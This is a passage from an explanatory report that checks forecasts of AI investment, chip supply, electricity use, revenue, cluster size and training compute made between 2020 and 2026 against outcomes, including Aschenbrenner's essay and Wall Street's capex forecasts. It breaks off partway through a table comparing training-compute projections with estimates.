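# Why forecasts of AI investment and compute resolved better than forecasts of AI capability, 2020 to 2026

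## What was forecast, and how can forecasts in dollars, chips and test scores be compared?

AI forecasters try to predict how much money companies will put into artificial intelligence, how much computing they will buy, and what the resulting systems will be able to do. Attendees at the Dartmouth conference, where AI got its name in the 1950s, answered a poll about the field's future, and for decades afterwards most forecasters tried to predict, in one form or another, when machines would match people. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) judged in *Forecasting AI Progress* that most of these attempts had not been very effective, and suspected that the vagueness of the target was to blame.

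From about 2018, researchers also began to plot things they could measure, especially the amount of computation used to train the largest systems, and to extrapolate the trends. Input forecasts predict what goes into AI development (money, chips, electrical power, computation). Capability forecasts predict what AI systems will be able to do, expressed as a test score, for example, or as a date for human-level AI. People often say that the input forecasts made between 2020 and 2026 came true and the capability forecasts did not. This is hard to check because the two kinds of forecast use different units, and the choice of unit can make the same error look small or enormous.

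### The chain from money to usefulness

Most of the money is capital expenditure, or capex, which is a company's spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and the chips inside them. A cluster is a set of chips wired together so that they can work on one training run. Training is the phase when a model learns from data. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do work.

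Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP its developer uses to train it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model built at the research institute Epoch AI, provides a rate for converting dollars to FLOP. An Nvidia H100 chip costs about $30,000 and performs around 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, or 3 × 10²² a year, so a dollar buys roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP for each year of use. This rate applies to small orders. A dollar buys less in a cluster of thousands of chips, which also needs cooling, power supply, fast connections and specialist staff.

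Even dollars, chips and compute do not convert cleanly into one another. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI report that Google DeepMind commissioned, gives two figures for the cost of a leading model: billions of dollars for the hardware, and hundreds of millions for the amortised cost of the computing, which counts only the share of the hardware's life that the model uses up. The number of chips is also an imperfect measure of compute, because newer chips are more powerful. Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, a family of AI chips that Google uses, rose about 65% in number between the second and third quarters of 2026 while their combined computing power doubled. Someone could also forecast the world's total compute correctly and still be badly wrong about the largest training run, because no single developer uses all of that compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimated that OpenAI,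 Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025.

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, as researchers find more efficient methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes the gain to be about threefold a year, so that a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by these gains. Companies don't report this number in their accounts, so forecasters have to infer it, and their estimates are imprecise. For image recognition, a common estimate is that the required compute halves every nine months, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months, which corresponds to a gain of between eightfold and about 1.4-fold a year.

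Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write the chain up to this point as two functions. Hardware price performance, *f_h*, turns an investment of *i* dollars into a budget of operations, and algorithmic efficiency, *f_a*, turns that budget into performance, so that

*p* = *f_a*(*f_h*(*i*)).

Both functions improve with time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But *p* is a narrow quantity, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. Pilz and colleagues use "capability" for what the model can do with that skill, such as solving a programming problem, and they warn that capabilities may appear abruptly and are harder to predict.

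Forecasters of AI capability mostly predict scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. A newer measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Neither directly measures usefulness. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it measurably changes the economy. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

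| Link | Counted in | What people forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Money | dollars | capex in a given year; the cost of training one model |
| Chips | number of chips, H100-equivalents, gigawatts | the size of the largest cluster |
| Training compute | FLOP | the largest training run by a given year |
| Effective compute | FLOP adjusted for better algorithms | the speed of algorithmic progress |
| Test scores | per cent correct, hours of human work | the best score on a named benchmark by a given date |
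| Usefulness | revenue, tasks automated, dates | when AI will do most human work |

Revenue belongs at the capability end of the table, since customers pay for what the systems do, but people tend to group it with the spending forecasts because it is measured in dollars. AI companies usually report it as annualized revenue, the latest month or quarter scaled up to a year.

People forecast compute and capabilities together because of the scaling hypothesis, the idea that general learning methods improve across many tasks mainly when developers train them with more compute and data. The best evidence for it comes from scaling laws, which are fitted curves that give a model's prediction error as a function of compute, data and model size. Anyone who accepts the hypothesis can use a forecast of training compute to predict much of what AI will be able to do, though the prediction is more uncertain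 than the compute forecast.

### Extending a trend, reading company plans, asking a panel

The simplest way to forecast is to plot past data and extend the line. In the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig did this with the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997, which is when it happened. Epoch AI treats this method as the proper baseline for inputs, which means finding out how fast a quantity has grown and why, then assuming that the growth will continue unless there is an obvious obstacle. The method needs an existing trend. If every model scores no better than chance on a test, forecasters cannot tell from the scores how much more compute it will take before they begin to climb.

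Forecasters can also use companies' own plans. Firms tell investors what they intend to spend and sign contracts for chips and power years ahead. Sarma and colleagues treat this investment as an implicit forecast by people with money at stake. They caution, however, that a firm may spend heavily because it fears a rival will develop the technology first, even if it hasn't concluded that the technology is close, and that the biggest spenders often make the boldest claims about it. Plans are also much better evidence about inputs than about capabilities, because a company can order chips for delivery in two years but can only predict what the model trained on them will do.

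Other forecasts come from panels. Researchers survey experts, run prediction markets in which people bet on outcomes, or hold tournaments that reward accuracy. In a Delphi exercise, experts answer, see a summary of one another's answers, and answer again. Panels can address questions for which no trend exists, so most dates for human-level AI come from them. Their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task ("high-level machine intelligence") was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which sounds much the same, was 2116.

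The same panel may forecast both test scores and a date for human-level AI, and readers can easily confuse the two. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast faster gains on benchmarks. The link is loose, though. Someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI can expect rapid gains on them and still forecast a late date.

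Most serious forecasts mix these methods. *AI in 2030* extends trends to the end of the decade, then checks them against spending plans that run to 2028. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked specialists to rate the importance of different methods. Combinations of statistics and judgement scored highest, at 4.52 out of 5, compared with 4.07 for extrapolation and 3.18 for prediction markets. Only six to eight people rated each of these, so the ordering is weak evidence at best.

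### Setting a miss in dollars beside a miss in marks

A forecast can be resolved only if there is an outcome to check it against and the forecaster stated the criteria in advance. Capex forecasts are fairly easy to resolve because listed companies publish the figure, even if the total includes things other than AI. Capability forecasts often don't meet these conditions. For example, Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027. That prediction was too vague to call true or false until Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* stated it more precisely and gave the new version a chance of about 6%.

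Once the outcome is known, the obvious measure of a forecast's accuracy is ratio error, the outcome divided by the forecast. A ratio error of 2 means the outcome was twice the forecast. The alternative is date error, which is how many months earlier or later than forecast a level was reached.

The same error in timing can produce different errors in level. Suppose a forecaster predicts that next December AI spending will be running at $100 billion a year, and the best model will score 20% on a very hard exam and 95% on an easier one. All three levels are reached in June, six months early. Spending is doubling every year, so by December it is running at $141 billion a year. The hard exam is on the steep part of its curve, so its score rises well above 20% by then, while the easier exam is near its ceiling, so its score can rise only slightly.

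| | Forecast for December | Actual in December | Ratio error | Date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, $ billion a year | 100 | 141 | 1.41 | 6 months early |
| Hard exam, % right | 20 | 60 | 3.0 | 6 months early |
| Hard exam, % wrong | 80 | 40 | 0.5 | 6 months early |
| Easy exam, % right | 95 | 99 | 1.04 | 6 months early |

The forecaster misjudged the pace of spending and of hard-exam scores by exactly the same amount, but in percentages, spending came in 41% above its forecast and the exam score 200% above its own. A newspaper would probably call the first forecast respectable and the second a failure. The exam percentage also changes if it is calculated from wrong answers instead of right ones, even though the results are the same.

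For a quantity that grows by a steady factor *g* each year, one measure converts into the other:

date error in months = 12 × ln(ratio error) ÷ ln(*g*).

The growth rates in *AI in 2030* show that the same proportional error can represent different amounts of time. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so at the lower rate a forecast that is off by a factor of two is off by six months. The cost of the hardware in leading clusters has grown 1.9-fold a year, so a forecast of that cost that is off by a factor of two is off by about thirteen months.

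Date error has no final value until the forecast level is reached, so it cannot yet measure the worst over-optimistic forecasts. It also needs a fairly continuous record, and it becomes absurdly large for a quantity that barely moves. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, avoids the wait by using a related measure, a "pace of progress" multiplier on which 1 means that events are on the scenario's schedule. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the multiplier for the quantitative predictions at roughly 65%, and its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the pace at 70–90%. A multiplier of 65% means that a development due thirteen months into the scenario would take twenty at that rate, not that AI reached 65% of the predicted level.

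Neither measure accounts for how sure the forecaster was. Where people gave probabilities, a third test, which works at every link of the chain, is how much probability they gave to what actually happened. If a panel gave a 30% chance to the range in which capex landed and a 3% chance to the range in which a benchmark score landed, the benchmark result surprised it far more, whatever units the forecasts used. A common scoring rule takes the natural logarithm of that probability, −1.2 for the 30% and −3.5 for the 3%, and so penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. The comparison is fair only if both forecasts divide the possibilities about equally finely, since using more ranges leaves less probability for each. Many forecasters gave only a single number, so this test can't be applied to them.

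An outcome of three times the forecast is a miss, though spending forecasts are often praised because they "came true or were exceeded". If spending is growing by half each year, the forecast was off by more than two and a half years, and a utility that had planned its power stations around it would have had too little capacity. When models beat a predicted score by a wide margin, by contrast, commentators usually say that the forecasters failed to see it coming. An overshoot is consistent with a forecast only if the forecaster gave a minimum, as Epoch AI does when it lists what AI will be able to do by 2030 "at minimum". A minimum is a weaker claim and earns less credit when it holds.

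## Did forecasts of AI spending and data centre construction come true?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay in which he argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. The chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* gives figures and dates for money, chips, electricity and revenue, which makes it one of the easiest input forecasts of the period to check. Dubach (2026) reviewed the essay in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found its computing and energy forecasts more convincing than its political ones. That verdict is about right, but some of the computing and energy forecasts did better than others.

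Aschenbrenner extrapolated both the size of the largest training cluster and total AI investment. He started with the cluster OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022, which he put at about 10,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips that would supply the same computing power), and assumed that the largest cluster would grow about 3.2-fold (half an order of magnitude) each year. He assumed that total investment would only double each year, because he expected a few leading labs to put a growing share of the world's chips into their biggest clusters.

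| Aschenbrenner's forecast | ~2024 | ~2026 | ~2028 | ~2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World AI investment in the year | $150 billion | $500 billion | $2 trillion | $8 trillion |
| AI chips shipped in the year, H100-equivalents | 5–10 million | tens of millions | 100 million | hundreds of millions |
| AI's electricity use, as a share of US generation | 1–2% | 5% | 20% | 100% |
| AI's share of TSMC's current advanced chip output | 5–10% | 25% | 100% | 400% |
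| Largest training cluster, H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Power for that cluster | 100 MW | 1 GW | 10 GW | 100 GW |
| Cost of that cluster | billions | tens of billions | hundreds of billions | over $1 trillion |

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced chips. The electricity row covers AI worldwide and uses US generation only for comparison. Aschenbrenner called all of these back-of-the-envelope calculations, and "tens of millions" is so wide a range that it would be hard to get wrong. He published in mid-2024, so the first column is closer to a description than a forecast.

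### World investment overshot the forecast

Goldman Sachs (2026) projects about $1 trillion of AI-related investment worldwide in 2026, including $581 billion in the United States. That is twice Aschenbrenner's forecast of $500 billion. He assumed spending would double every year, so the projection is a year ahead of his forecast. He also cited a forecast by the chipmaker AMD of a $400 billion market for AI chips by 2027, which he took to imply more than $700 billion of total AI spending. If Goldman Sachs is right, spending will pass that level in 2026, a year early.

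The trillion-dollar figure is a projection for an unfinished year, and it depends on what counts as AI-related. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* counts all spending on software, computers and data centres, which comes to more than $1 trillion in the United States alone.

Company accounts provide a more conservative check. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the latest 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets $720–740 billion. Some of that is unrelated to AI, because Amazon also builds warehouses. Its cloud division accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion of capex in the third quarter. Removing a similar non-cloud share from Amazon's full-year total leaves roughly $650 billion for the four companies, 1.3 times the forecast.

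Even that figure leaves out spending by other companies. Goldman Sachs makes the same criticism of using the big cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, as a stand-in for the world, since this omits private firms and firms in Asia. SpaceX, for example, planned $88 billion of investment for 2026, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by the news site Finance.ua. The essay's forecast, which many readers thought extravagant, was therefore too low, probably by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.

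Spending was already above Aschenbrenner's path in 2025. The path implies $270–300 billion for that year. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the capex of the five largest US technology firms at $380 billion, and Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $416 billion for a set of companies that it doesn't list.

### Chips and electricity were close to the forecast

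Nobody publishes a count of AI chips shipped each year, so the chip forecast can only be checked indirectly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. Aschenbrenner forecast yearly shipments, which have to be added up to compare with that total. He forecast 5–10 million for 2024, and doubling that for 2025 gives 15–30 million over the two years. The ratio error, the estimate divided by the forecast, is between 0.7 and 1.3. It would be a little lower if the sum included chips shipped in early 2026.

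*Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, predicted that the world's stock of AI compute would grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. At that rate, the stock would reach roughly 26 million in May 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million is about 80% of that, which puts the stock about four months behind the forecast. Two teams counting chips by different methods could easily disagree by this much about the starting point, so the error may not be real.

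Morgan Stanley projected early in 2025 that AI processors would use 688,000 wafers that year. That would be 14% of TSMC's advanced wafers if, as Aschenbrenner had assumed, TSMC could make about 400,000 a month, or 4.8 million a year. He had forecast that AI's share would rise from 5–10% in 2024 to 25% in 2026, which implies about the same figure for 2025. This compares one forecast with another, but Morgan Stanley's was made much closer to the event and drew on supply-chain data.

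Aschenbrenner assumed that each H100-equivalent would need 1 kilowatt of electricity, including cooling and the rest of the building. At that rate, the 20 million that Epoch AI estimated would draw 20 gigawatts. Over a full year they would use 175 terawatt-hours, or 4.1% of the 4,250 terawatt-hours that the United States generates. He forecast 5% for 2026, and the number of chips was still growing in May. The calculation probably overstates actual use, because newer chips do more work per watt and no data centre runs at full power all year. It also uses the same estimate of 20 million as the chip comparison, so the two checks aren't independent.

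The US Department of Energy made a more conventional forecast at the end of 2024. It estimated that data centres of all kinds had used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, and predicted that they would use 6.7–12% by 2028. To reach that range, their share has to grow by 9–22% a year, which means their own demand has to grow by roughly 10–25% a year, allowing for slow growth in total consumption. Dubach cites an estimate by S&P, the financial data company, that their demand for grid power rose 22% in 2025, near the top of that range. The department deserves only modest credit, because its upper figure for 2028 is almost twice its lower one and one year of growth out of five is weak evidence.

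### The largest cluster fell behind in 2025

Aschenbrenner's figure for 2024 was right. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the limits to growth in compute, Elon Musk's xAI trained Grok 3 and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 that year on about 100,000 H100s each. But xAI switched on a cluster of that size within weeks of Aschenbrenner's essay, so he was reporting construction that was almost finished.

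Aschenbrenner's forecast that the largest cluster would grow from 100,000 chips in 2024 to a million in 2026 implies about 316,000 in 2025. In the middle of that year the largest known clusters had between 100,000 and 200,000. Meta had told investors that it was training its Llama 4 models on more than 100,000 H100s, and xAI was expanding its Memphis site from 100,000 chips to 200,000. The ratio error (actual size divided by forecast size) was 0.3 to 0.6, a shortfall of 0.2 to 0.5 orders of magnitude. At the growth rate Aschenbrenner assumed, the largest cluster was between five months and a year late, while total investment was ahead of schedule.

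Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026, a single cluster with the computing power of a million H100s and one gigawatt of electricity, may turn out better. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, will have 400,000–500,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in 2026, equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. The Information reported a planned capacity there of 1.2 gigawatts by the middle of the year. If OpenAI and its partners deliver that, both of Aschenbrenner's figures will be within about 20% of the outcome. But these are plans, and workers had only just finished the frame of the eighth building when The Information reported them. The site could also host several separate clusters rather than the single one he forecast.

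Some lateness was predictable from the historical trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading company-owned systems had grown 2.7-fold a year. Starting from 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2024, that rate gives about 730,000 in 2026, compared with the million Aschenbrenner forecast. The difference in cost is much larger. The cost of the leading systems has only about doubled each year, while Aschenbrenner forecast that it would multiply by about ten every two years. If cost doubled annually from the $500 million he estimated for GPT-4's cluster in 2022, it would reach $128 billion in 2030, compared with his forecast of more than $1 trillion.

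Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a further reason to expect delay. It starts from the compute OpenAI owned or rented, which was probably worth over $15 billion and had been growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the total would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, the same year as in Aschenbrenner's forecast. But Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time needed to build, because projects of that size need new power stations and chip factories as well as new buildings. This moves the date to about 2035. The estimate covers all of a lab's compute, so a single trillion-dollar cluster would presumably come later still.

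### AI revenue was the clearest miss

Aschenbrenner's main revenue forecast was that a big technology company, such as Google or Microsoft, would reach $100 billion of annualized AI revenue by about mid-2026. He extrapolated from OpenAI, whose annualized revenue had reportedly grown from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. Doubling every six months would bring OpenAI to $10 billion by late 2024 or early 2025, and he then applied the same rate to the big companies.

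His arithmetic was slightly off. Growing from $10 billion to $100 billion takes 3.3 doublings, or twenty months at one doubling every six months, so a company that reached $10 billion in early 2025 would reach $100 billion in the autumn of 2026. His forecast for the $10 billion mark was fairly accurate. Microsoft reported in January 2025 that its AI business was running at $13 billion a year, and OpenAI reached $10 billion that June, a few months late.

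The second step did not come true. Catalyst's *Follow the Money* (2026) lists revenue of $47 billion for Anthropic in May 2026 and $25 billion for OpenAI in February, and estimates about $15 billion for Google's Gemini. *The Warring States Period*, an essay about competition between the AI labs, gives a later estimate of over $60 billion for Anthropic. If Anthropic counts as "a big tech company", the ratio error is 0.5 to 0.6, which is a delay of four to seven months at Aschenbrenner's rate of growth. For Google, a company he named, the ratio error is 0.15 if only Gemini counts. That is too low, because Google also rents computing power to other AI developers, and it doesn't publish a figure for all its AI revenue.

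Elsewhere in the essay, Aschenbrenner made a looser forecast, quoted in AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025), that AI would drive "$100B+ annual revenues for big tech companies" by 2025 or 2026. If that means the companies' combined revenues, and if Anthropic and OpenAI count as big tech, the forecast was right or nearly right. Catalyst's figures for the leading labs add up to almost $90 billion, and some of those figures are several months out of date. But he explained the one-company version at length and called it a key milestone.

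### Wall Street's forecasts were too low three years running

Aschenbrenner was one person writing an essay, whereas investment banks employ analysts to forecast company spending. Investors normally use the average of these analysts' estimates, known as the consensus. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, the consensus implied that the hyperscalers' capex would grow about 20% that year, but it grew more than 50% both times (Goldman Sachs, 2025). Applying 20% growth to Vanguard's totals for the preceding years gives forecasts of about $185 billion for 2024 and $290 billion for 2025, compared with actual spending of $241 billion and $416 billion.

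The consensus for 2026 moved much further. It was $402 billion in August 2025, according to Morningstar's *A $400 billion bonanza* (2025). Barton's *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle* put it at about $518 billion after the companies' results in late 2025, 65% above what analysts had expected at the beginning of the year, which implies about $314 billion in January. It then rose by $127 billion to $667 billion while the companies were publishing their fourth-quarter results, according to Goldman Sachs figures reported in Finviz's *AI Overdrive*.

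The table compares these forecasts with outcomes and includes the companies' own announcements, which investors call guidance. The 2025 guidance is Reuters' total for the four companies from early that year, and the 2026 guidance is Fitzgerald's. The 2026 outcome is the midpoint of the four companies' October guidance, since the year isn't over.

| Year of spending | Forecast made | By | Forecast, $ billion | Outcome, $ billion | Ratio error |
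|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | January 2024 | analysts | 185 | 241 | 1.3 |
| 2025 | January 2025 | analysts | 290 | 416 | 1.4 |
| 2025 | early 2025 | companies | 320 | 416 | 1.3 |
| 2025 | August 2025 | analysts | 350 | 416 | 1.2 |
| 2026 | January 2025 | analysts | 314 | 730 | 2.3 |
| 2026 | August 2025 | analysts | 402 | 730 | 1.8 |
| 2026 | late 2025 | analysts | 518 | 730 | 1.4 |
| 2026 | January 2026, before results | analysts | 540 | 730 | 1.4 |
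| 2026 | early 2026, after results | analysts | 667 | 730 | 1.1 |
| 2026 | January 2026 | companies | 640+ | 730 | 1.1 |
| 2026 | July 2026 | companies | 720–745 | 730 | 1.0 |

The sources don't all cover exactly the same companies, and some include leased equipment, but these differences are small compared with the forecast errors. Barton's and Finviz's growth rates imply 2025 spending of $402 billion and $412 billion, close to Vanguard's $416 billion.

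At the start of each year, analysts' forecasts for that year were too low by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4. Spending was growing so fast that these forecasts were only six to eight months behind. Forecasts made almost two years ahead were too low by a factor of 2.3, or about a year and a half behind. In January 2025, analysts expected the companies to spend less in 2026 than they actually spent in 2025. Kindig (2026), in *AI Capex to Hit $1 Trillion*, puts the final gap for 2026 even higher, at over 150% above the first estimates. Kindig writes for investors in AI stocks and Barton works for an investment firm, so both have an interest in the claim that Wall Street's forecasts are too low, but their numbers agree with those of Goldman Sachs and Morningstar.

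The companies themselves also guessed low, though by less. Fitzgerald's record of guidance for 2026 has every one of them higher in October than in January:

| | January, $ billion | July, $ billion | October, $ billion | October ÷ January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | 1.10 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | 1.11 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | 1.12 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 175 | 170 | up to 1.21 |

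Analysts did much better once they had seen these announcements. In February, Chalfin and Pugh (2026) reported in *Hyperscaler Capex 2026* that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Meta planned to spend far more than the consensus forecast, and raised their own estimate for the five largest spenders to about $750 billion. Later that year, the consensus for the hyperscalers was about $800 billion. Such forecasts may have been accurate partly because companies had already committed the money.

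Forecasts erred in both directions. Microsoft's capex for the third quarter of 2026 was $45.2 billion. Analysts' average forecast, according to the Israeli news site ynet, was $50.67 billion, or 12% too high. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) cites Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, who blamed late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers and said that demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft cut its guidance for the year by $5 billion for the same reason.

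This kind of spending does not always beat expectations. Vanguard's totals fell from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023, after two years of strong growth, so a forecast made at the end of 2022 by extending the trend would have been too high. The three years of underestimates all come from one boom, so they are weaker evidence than three independent mistakes would be.

Analysts repeatedly expected a slowdown that didn't come. In late 2025, with capex growing 75% a year, they expected growth to fall to 25% by the end of 2026, according to Goldman Sachs. Fitzgerald puts growth at 84% in the third quarter of 2026. Analysts have also been raising their estimates for later years. iTiger's *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* reports that they raised their 2027 figure for Alphabet from $82 billion to $301 billion.

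Vanguard's consensus forecast is still for a plateau, with hyperscalers spending $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. If hyperscalers keep the share of world AI investment in Goldman Sachs's 2026 figures, about four-fifths, worldwide investment would be roughly $1.5 trillion in 2028, compared with Aschenbrenner's forecast of $2 trillion. By 2030, Aschenbrenner's forecast is more than five times as high.

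### Accurate, too low, and late

The next table has the results for Aschenbrenner's forecasts, along with the two others for compute and electricity.

| Forecast | Outcome so far | Ratio error | Date error |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI investment in 2026, $500 billion | $650 billion to $1 trillion | 1.3–2.0 | 5–12 months early |
| AI chips shipped in 2024–25, 15–30 million H100-equivalents | about 20 million in existence, May 2026 | 0.7–1.3 | about on time |
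| World AI compute, May 2026, 26 million (*AI 2027*) | about 20 million | 0.8 | about 4 months late |
| AI electricity in 2026, 5% of US generation | about 4% in May, by calculation | 0.8 | about on time |
| Growth in US data centres' demand, 10–25% a year (Department of Energy) | 22% in 2025 | inside the range | none |
| Largest cluster in 2024, 100,000 | about 100,000 | 1.0 | none |
| Largest cluster in 2025, 316,000 | 100,000–200,000 | 0.3–0.6 | 5–12 months late |
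| Largest cluster in 2026, 1 million | 1.1 million planned | open | open |
| One company's AI revenue in mid-2026, $100 billion | about $15 billion (Gemini) to over $60 billion (Anthropic) | 0.15–0.6 | at least 4 months late |

The forecasts of chips and electricity were accurate, though both the forecasts and the figures for actual use are rough estimates. Forecasters underestimated investment, and the analysts who followed the companies most closely underestimated it more than Aschenbrenner did. The largest cluster in 2025 and AI revenue were both behind forecast.

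The two quantities that ran late, the size of the record cluster and Aschenbrenner's revenue milestone, each depend on a single company. World investment can grow through many firms buying at once, wherever they can find land and power, so a delay at one site hardly changes the total. A record cluster needs all its chips, buildings and electricity in one place at the same time. The revenue milestone required one company to reach $100 billion a year in revenue, and in mid-2026 several companies were sharing that market.

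## Did forecasts of the largest training runs come true?

Forecasters who extended the trend in training compute were roughly right until mid-2025. Forecasts from 2018 and 2020 were too high, and a 2022 panel's forecasts were far too low. The largest known training run has not grown since mid-2025, though total spending has kept rising.

### The 2018 trend broke almost at once

The best-known early measurement was OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). The researchers plotted 15 systems and found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That is more than elevenfold a year, and a 300,000-fold increase in total. They said people should prepare for systems "far outside today's capabilities" as long as the trend continued, but they did not predict that it would. Two months later, Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) argued that experiments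 growing this fast would soon become unaffordable.

He was right about the trend. The forum post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* added later experiments to OpenAI's chart and found that the compute of the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, while the trend implied about ten doublings. The post makes the slowdown look sharper than it was, because OpenAI's series ended with AlphaGo Zero, a game-playing program that used most of its compute to simulate games. Epoch AI treats AlphaGo Zero as an outlier. Without it and the related AlphaGo Master, the compute of the largest models still grew 4.2-fold a year after 2018.

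Epoch AI fitted its own trend to a much larger set of models and, in its 2024 update, recommended four- to fivefold growth a year as the baseline for forecasts. It tested that rate by extrapolating from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP and released in 2020. The extrapolation gives 1–3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023, compared with an estimated 2 × 10²⁵, and 4–8 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini Ultra that December, compared with an estimated 5 × 10²⁵.

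This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers already had both models in their data when they chose the rate. Using only data up to June 2020, they found that training compute grew 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for the largest ones. Extrapolating at those rates gives between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. The outcome falls within that range, but the top is almost nine times the bottom.

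Models released after the 2024 update are a fairer test. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. Extending the trend from GPT-3 gives between 4 × 10²⁶ and 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP for that date, so the trend held for another year. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months from GPT-3 onwards, the largest training run would by then have used about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 160 times as much as Grok 4.

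Grok 4 was still the largest known run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, which lists data from July 2026. By that month the trend implied a run of 1.4–5.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so Grok 4 used between a tenth and a third of the forecast compute.

### The billion-dollar run is late

As part of estimating when AI might transform the economy, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast in 2020 that a training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, for 246 million hours of H100 use at about $2 an hour. No costlier run from 2025 is publicly known, so the highest known cost was about half her forecast, a ratio error of 0.5.

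Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the record cost would have passed $1 billion around May 2026. But Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts the costliest run to date using Epoch AI's database, still showed a record in the hundreds of millions of dollars in July 2026. So Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion run was at least seven months too early, unless a developer has not disclosed the cost of a more expensive run.

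Her early spending forecasts were also too high. She expected the largest training run to cost $20 million by the end of 2020 and $80 million by the end of 2021, but GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million and GPT-4 about $50 million in 2022. She thought private models might cost two to eight times as much as public ones, so they could account for some of the gap. By 2022 she had become less confident in the $1 billion figure.

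The other notable forecast of training costs missed by much more, in the opposite direction. In the summer of 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked experts and practised forecasters how much the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost. The median answer was about $100 million, and even the 95th-percentile answer was only $250 million. Grok 4 cost almost five times the median, five years before the forecast date. The participants answered before ChatGPT came out and before anyone had published much about GPT-4, but GPT-3 had already shown that scaling worked.

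### Half an order of magnitude a year

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner assumed that the training compute of leading models would keep growing by half an order of magnitude (a factor of 3.16) a year, the same rate he assumed for clusters. The table projects this growth from GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, March 2023) and compares the result with Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Released | Rule, FLOP | Estimate, FLOP | Ratio error |
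|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 4.9 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.4 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 |
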